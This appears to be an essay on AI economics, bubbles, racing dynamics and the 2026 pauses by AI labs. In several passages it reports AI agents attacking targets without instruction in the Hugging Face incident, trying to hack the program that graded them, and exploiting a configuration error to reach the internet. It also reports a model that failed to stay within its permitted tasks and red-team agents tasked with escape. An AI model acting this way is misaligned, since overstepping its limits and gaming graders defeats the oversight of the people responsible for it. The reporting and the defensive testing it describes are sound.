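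Caballero's result also fails if depreciation is too high, because the high level of capital exists only if AI capital earns more than it costs to replace. In the example above it earned 14 per cent, which was enough when 10 per cent wore out each year. If 25 per cent wore out each year, there would be no threshold to reach, and even strong optimism would not raise capital permanently.

Some of what AI companies buy will last longer than the chips. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can serve several generations of hardware. Still, Microsoft said in January 2026 that about two thirds of its capital spending that quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors.

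A bust would also leave behind better methods and trained researchers, which do not wear out as chips do. These may be the boom's most valuable product. How widely the methods spread will depend partly on what the companies publish. Some companies have become more secretive, but employees who change jobs take a lot of knowledge with them.

### A defence of bubbles

Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter about finance and technology, and Tobias Huber defend some bubbles in their book *Boom* (2024). They think rich countries have become too cautious and that this has slowed technological progress. In their view, a bubble makes many people take the same risk at the same time, so the different parts of a new technology arrive together. Hobart and Huber approve of bubbles in which investors bet that the future will be very different. They contrast these with bubbles like the American housing boom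 of the 2000s, in which people borrow heavily to bet that existing trends will continue. Their examples of useful bubbles include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, Moore's law and fracking.

Shleifer's model contains a version of their argument. If firms can recover the fixed costs of innovation only during a large boom, a government that smooths out the economy's ups and downs can stop technological progress altogether.

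Fracking is probably Hobart and Huber's best example. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2020 that American shale companies had spent about $300 billion more than they had taken in since 2010. Many went bankrupt, and investors lost a great deal. But the companies' engineers learned to drill much more cheaply, and America became the world's largest oil producer.

Research on venture capital also gives them some support. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in 2013 that American start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt if they had received their first funding in years when investors were enthusiastic. But those that went public were worth more and had more patents than similar companies funded in quieter years. Enthusiastic investors apparently funded riskier ideas as well as worse ones.

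An obvious objection to *Boom* is that Hobart and Huber start from technologies that succeeded. One could also list failures, such as hydrogen cars and the many dotcom companies that left nothing behind. Some of their examples were also not really bubbles. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had no shareholders, and the American government paid for them because of a war and a rivalry with the Soviet Union. They show that a determined effort can achieve a lot, but they provide little evidence about whether overpriced shares help.

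It is also hard to tell a useful bubble from a wasteful one before it bursts. In 1999, investors in fibre companies and in online pet shops were all betting on a future very different from the present. Wang and Chen cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not lower average returns, so rising prices alone are a poor guide. The engineers and money that a bubble attracts would also otherwise have gone to other projects. To show that fracking or fibre was worth the losses, Hobart and Huber would need to estimate what those projects would have been.

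Their argument is still plausible for technologies that need many separate investments at once and leave behind durable equipment or widely shared knowledge. AI meets the first condition better than the second.

### Where AI meets the condition

Among forecasts about AI, those about the supply of computing power can most plausibly fulfil themselves. TSMC has little reason to build another factory for AI chips, or turbine makers to expand, unless they expect years of orders. AI companies, in turn, cannot plan much larger models unless someone is building that capacity. If all of them expect the world to have ten times as much computing power in 2030, they may well build it, but they won't if none of them expects it.

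Even here, not all extra spending buys more computing. BIS economists report shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and while these last, part of the money goes on higher prices. Companies also respond to the shortages by signing long contracts for future capacity, which increases their losses if demand is lower than expected.

Belief may matter less than these chains of suppliers suggest, because a handful of companies buy most of the equipment. Amazon or Microsoft can guarantee demand for a power company by signing a contract with it, much as the investor with all 100 units could act alone.

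Expectations can also affect which kind of AI improves. Chip makers design processors to run today's models well, programmers write software for those processors, and students learn the methods that employers use. A different design that might work as well in principle looks worse in practice because nobody has built the hardware for it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in 2020. A lack of suitable hardware held back neural networks until graphics cards made for gaming turned out to suit them.

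Optimistic investors can buy more compute, but their optimism does not change what a given amount of compute can achieve. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute lets a model handle tasks 2.8 times as long, if its methods stay the same. Investors who believe in the technology enough to buy ten times the compute can therefore fulfil a forecast of tasks 2.8 times as long. That would not be enough to fulfil a forecast of tasks ten times as long, which would need more than 150 times the compute. Investors can also fund research into methods that give better returns, but their belief cannot guarantee that researchers will find any.

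The same applies to whether current methods can produce AGI. If they can't, AI could follow the example in which optimists expected 12 points and got 7. The spending would make models more useful, but not useful enough to repay investors who had paid for AGI, and funding would then fall. Products that customers already pay for, such as coding tools, are closer to the example in which progress was 11 points without any help. Companies would probably keep improving those products even if everyone stopped expecting AGI, though more slowly and with smaller budgets.

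Pessimism is harder to test than optimism. Investors who spend 100 units learn what the money buys, even if the result is less than they hoped. But if they expect 2 points and spend nothing, they get 2 points in both of the first two examples, so they never find out whether the money would have brought 12 points or only 7.

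## Forecasts that lead to restraint, and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

Someone who expects rapid AI progress may want to speed the work up or slow it down. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever used a forecast of AGI to argue that OpenAI should buy thousands more chips. In July 2026 he still expected AI to become extremely powerful, but he supported an open letter about slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it.

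Sarma and colleagues cover only part of this in their RAND report, which language models largely drafted. They contrast optimistic forecasts with pessimistic ones, but someone can be optimistic about how fast AI will improve and pessimistic about what it will do. They list urgency about regulation among the things that may speed AI up, although regulation could easily slow it down. They also warn that forecasts may provoke rules with unintended effects, but their only historical example is Moore's law, a forecast that encouraged investment.

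How people respond to a forecast of powerful AI also depends on what they expect others to do.

| | Expects others to hold back | Expects others to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees mainly a prize** | Builds, without much hurry | Builds fast, to get there first |
| **Sees mainly a danger** | Holds back | Builds, hoping to be more careful than the others, or campaigns for rules |

Altman was in the bottom right when he proposed the laboratory that became OpenAI. People in the bottom left invest less when their expectations rise, which makes the loop strength *k* negative. If *k* is −0.5, a rise in expectations shrinks to two thirds of its original size. AI has people in all four positions, so the overall effect depends largely on which of them control the budgets.

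### Warnings meant to defeat themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his essay on the incident, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He published the warning to persuade companies and governments to prevent this.

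If no such attack happens by September 2027, that alone won't show whether the warning helped prevent it or was wrong. Amodei's forecast is about what agents could do, so evaluators could test it by running agents on an isolated copy of part of the internet. If the agents succeeded there while companies kept them contained elsewhere, the precautions would be part of the reason no attack had happened.

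### The case that competition makes AI unstoppable

The belief that nobody can stop AI is also a forecast, and it may help make itself true. A developer who thinks the others will carry on has a reason to carry on too. But AI could also be unstoppable whatever anyone believes.

Allan Dafoe makes the best case for this in his interview with 80,000 Hours. An older saying from a historian is that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one of them uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen without anyone wanting or foreseeing it, because the groups that refuse will control less and less.

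Some critics say that talking about AGI as if it were inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste effort on changes that the system will fully counteract. His example is the recovery of Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the Second World War. This is good evidence that economies recover from destruction, but it is little evidence about whether governments or companies can hold back a particular technology.

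Dafoe's argument also works better for technologies that people already use. A software company that refuses to use AI coding tools may well lose business to one that adopts them. But nobody has AGI yet, so no company has lost business to a rival that has it. Companies hurrying to build AGI are responding to a forecast of competition, and that forecast can change.

### Views of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate over AI between "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Transformationalists and skeptics disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technology takes in the long run.

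The historian Henry Adams held an early version of the strong view. In 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was certain to arrive, even though nobody could yet say how. Ten years later he added as a reason that people would do anything to be the first to build such machines, because they had so much to gain.

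Fisher and Severini point out that this belief creates the pressure it describes, because people who accept it try to move first. Someone who sees them racing may conclude that Vinge was right about human nature, even though some of them may be racing because they believed him.

They are less persuasive when they treat the disagreement as mainly philosophical. Whether intelligence needs biology may be a philosophical question, but measurements of what current models can do are directly relevant to how fast AI is likely to improve. Two people who share a view of history could also disagree about AI because one has used it more.

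### When it pays to copy the other side

Grace rejects the idea that competition must lead to a race. She argues that people have slowed many valuable technologies before, often in countries with very different cultures. She also uses some simple games in which two players each choose to build AI or pass. A player who builds loses 1 unit, but takes 10 units from the other player if the other passes. Building also has some chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table shows a player's expected gain or loss.

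| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | If the other builds | If the other passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build: −1; pass: −10 | Build: 9; pass: 0 | Always build |
| 50% | Build: −6; pass: −10 | Build: −1; pass: 0 | Do what the other does |
| 100% | Build: −11; pass: −10 | Build: −11; pass: 0 | Always pass |

Only the first game is an arms race. In the second, both players building and both players passing are stable outcomes, so a belief that the other will build can fulfil itself. In the third, neither player has reason to build, so they need no treaty to hold back.

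With these payoffs, copying the other player is best when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that, building is best whatever the other does. Grace wrote in 2022 that the typical AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. If, as in the game, destruction is no worse than losing to a rival, this estimate seems to support racing. If destruction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, copying is best from a risk of about 8 per cent upwards, and much more depends on what each player expects of the other.

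Even in that version, a little suspicion can be enough to start a race. At a 10 per cent risk of destruction, a player should build if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the other will. At a 50 per cent risk, she should build only if she is more than 92 per cent sure that the other will build. So people who agree that rivals will probably proceed can still disagree about whether to join them, because they disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing.

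Grace says her numbers are invented, and real companies do not make a single choice between building and passing. In a more detailed model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other side. She gives an example in which working only on safety is still the best response to an opponent who invests everything in speed. This result depends on the opponent using half of that safety work, which a rival in a hurry might not do.

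One can also object that AI lacks the features that made past restraint possible. Thalidomide had visibly harmed babies, and reactor accidents frightened even people who knew no physics, but the worst dangers of AI are still hypothetical and experts disagree about them. Banning human cloning cost the economy little, whereas limits on AI could cost it a great deal. Such limits would also have to take effect quickly in several countries, and few earlier technologies combined all these difficulties.

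Each part of the objection has an answer, though some answers are better than others. Most proposals to slow AI would leave existing models alone, so much of the loss would be missed opportunities, which societies have often accepted. Disagreement among experts today is a poor reason to think they will never agree, and worried people who keep quiet because there is no consensus make one less likely.

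The Hugging Face attack in 2026 strengthened the case for restraint by giving people a real incident to point to, though it was hardly a disaster. But the money at stake also grew enormously that year, which weakened the case. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its new shareholders could lose a lot from a long pause.

### What the companies held back in 2026

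In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Its policy now assumes that others would carry on if it paused.

*Pacing the Frontier* described the same problem in July: each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, though they did not yet ask anyone to do so. One supporter of the letter warned in a comment that bad implementation could make things worse.

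After the Hugging Face attack, companies held some work back. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement.

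Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had thought earlier calls for a slowdown made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then having democratic countries jointly limit the pace of progress, then holding talks with authoritarian governments. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), though they gave up nothing by endorsing it.

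OpenAI soon stopped work again, pausing training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited access to the internet. At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

President Trump did not join the calls for restraint and vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it set no limit on the speed of AI development.

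### Whether the pauses lasted

OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to block internet access and have teams of agents try to escape, then fixed the flaws they found. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, and said they had not verified the fixes.

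These pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice, even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong, as a factory stops a production line to repair a machine, so the pauses are consistent with the view that AI is unstoppable.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is better evidence that a forecast can lead to restraint. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also barred new frontier models, for their first 14 days, from helping with research on more capable ones. It had moved dozens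 of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

The delay is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a note in which Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments continue. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Outsiders cannot check whether the training run would otherwise have started on time.

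The rest of the industry did not stop either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

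### Slowing without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, values its benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. These reasons do not rule out a delay.

He thinks Anthropic can influence its rivals' safety practices more strongly if it leads, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A developer who says that others would have advanced anyway should therefore exclude any progress that its own lead caused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

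Amodei wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, with exceptions for safety work. A law would reduce each company's fear that its rivals will carry on. It would also address a legal obstacle, since competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of running a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to a longer Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

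Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit as their safety methods improved. They suggested tracking intelligence by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A limit would be difficult to enforce unless companies used the same method. OpenAI also didn't say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

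People on both sides have financial motives. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry should slow down, but his company sells the industry its chips. The Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down suits the laboratories, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want to see a route to profit. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's announcement, by 5 or 16 per cent depending on the report. The same day, a broker recommended the shares and a major index added them, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

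### China and the followers

The most common reason for thinking that a slowdown wouldn't last is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China probably wouldn't, because Chinese laboratories rely on American progress. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and read about promising techniques. The article estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work.

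If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. If the companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk.

These estimates are uncertain, but the reasoning behind them weakens the claim that other developers will carry on even if the leaders slow down, since some can advance quickly only because the leaders do. The reasoning gives less support to one company slowing down alone. If only Anthropic slowed down, for example, followers could still learn from Google's new models.

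### The effect on progress

Nobody has shown that the pauses measurably slowed AI, and the shorter ones were probably too short for anyone to detect an effect. If time horizons double every 89 days, 11 days without any progress at OpenAI would have shortened the tasks its models could handle by about 8 per cent. METR corrected some of its own measurements by more than that in March.

Six weeks without any progress would make a larger difference, about 28 per cent, but Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing. The companies also haven't held back spending on hardware, and the largest buyers raised their planned spending in October. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year across the industry. If Anthropic's supply of chips grows as fast, a training run that starts six weeks late could use a fifth more compute than one that started on time.
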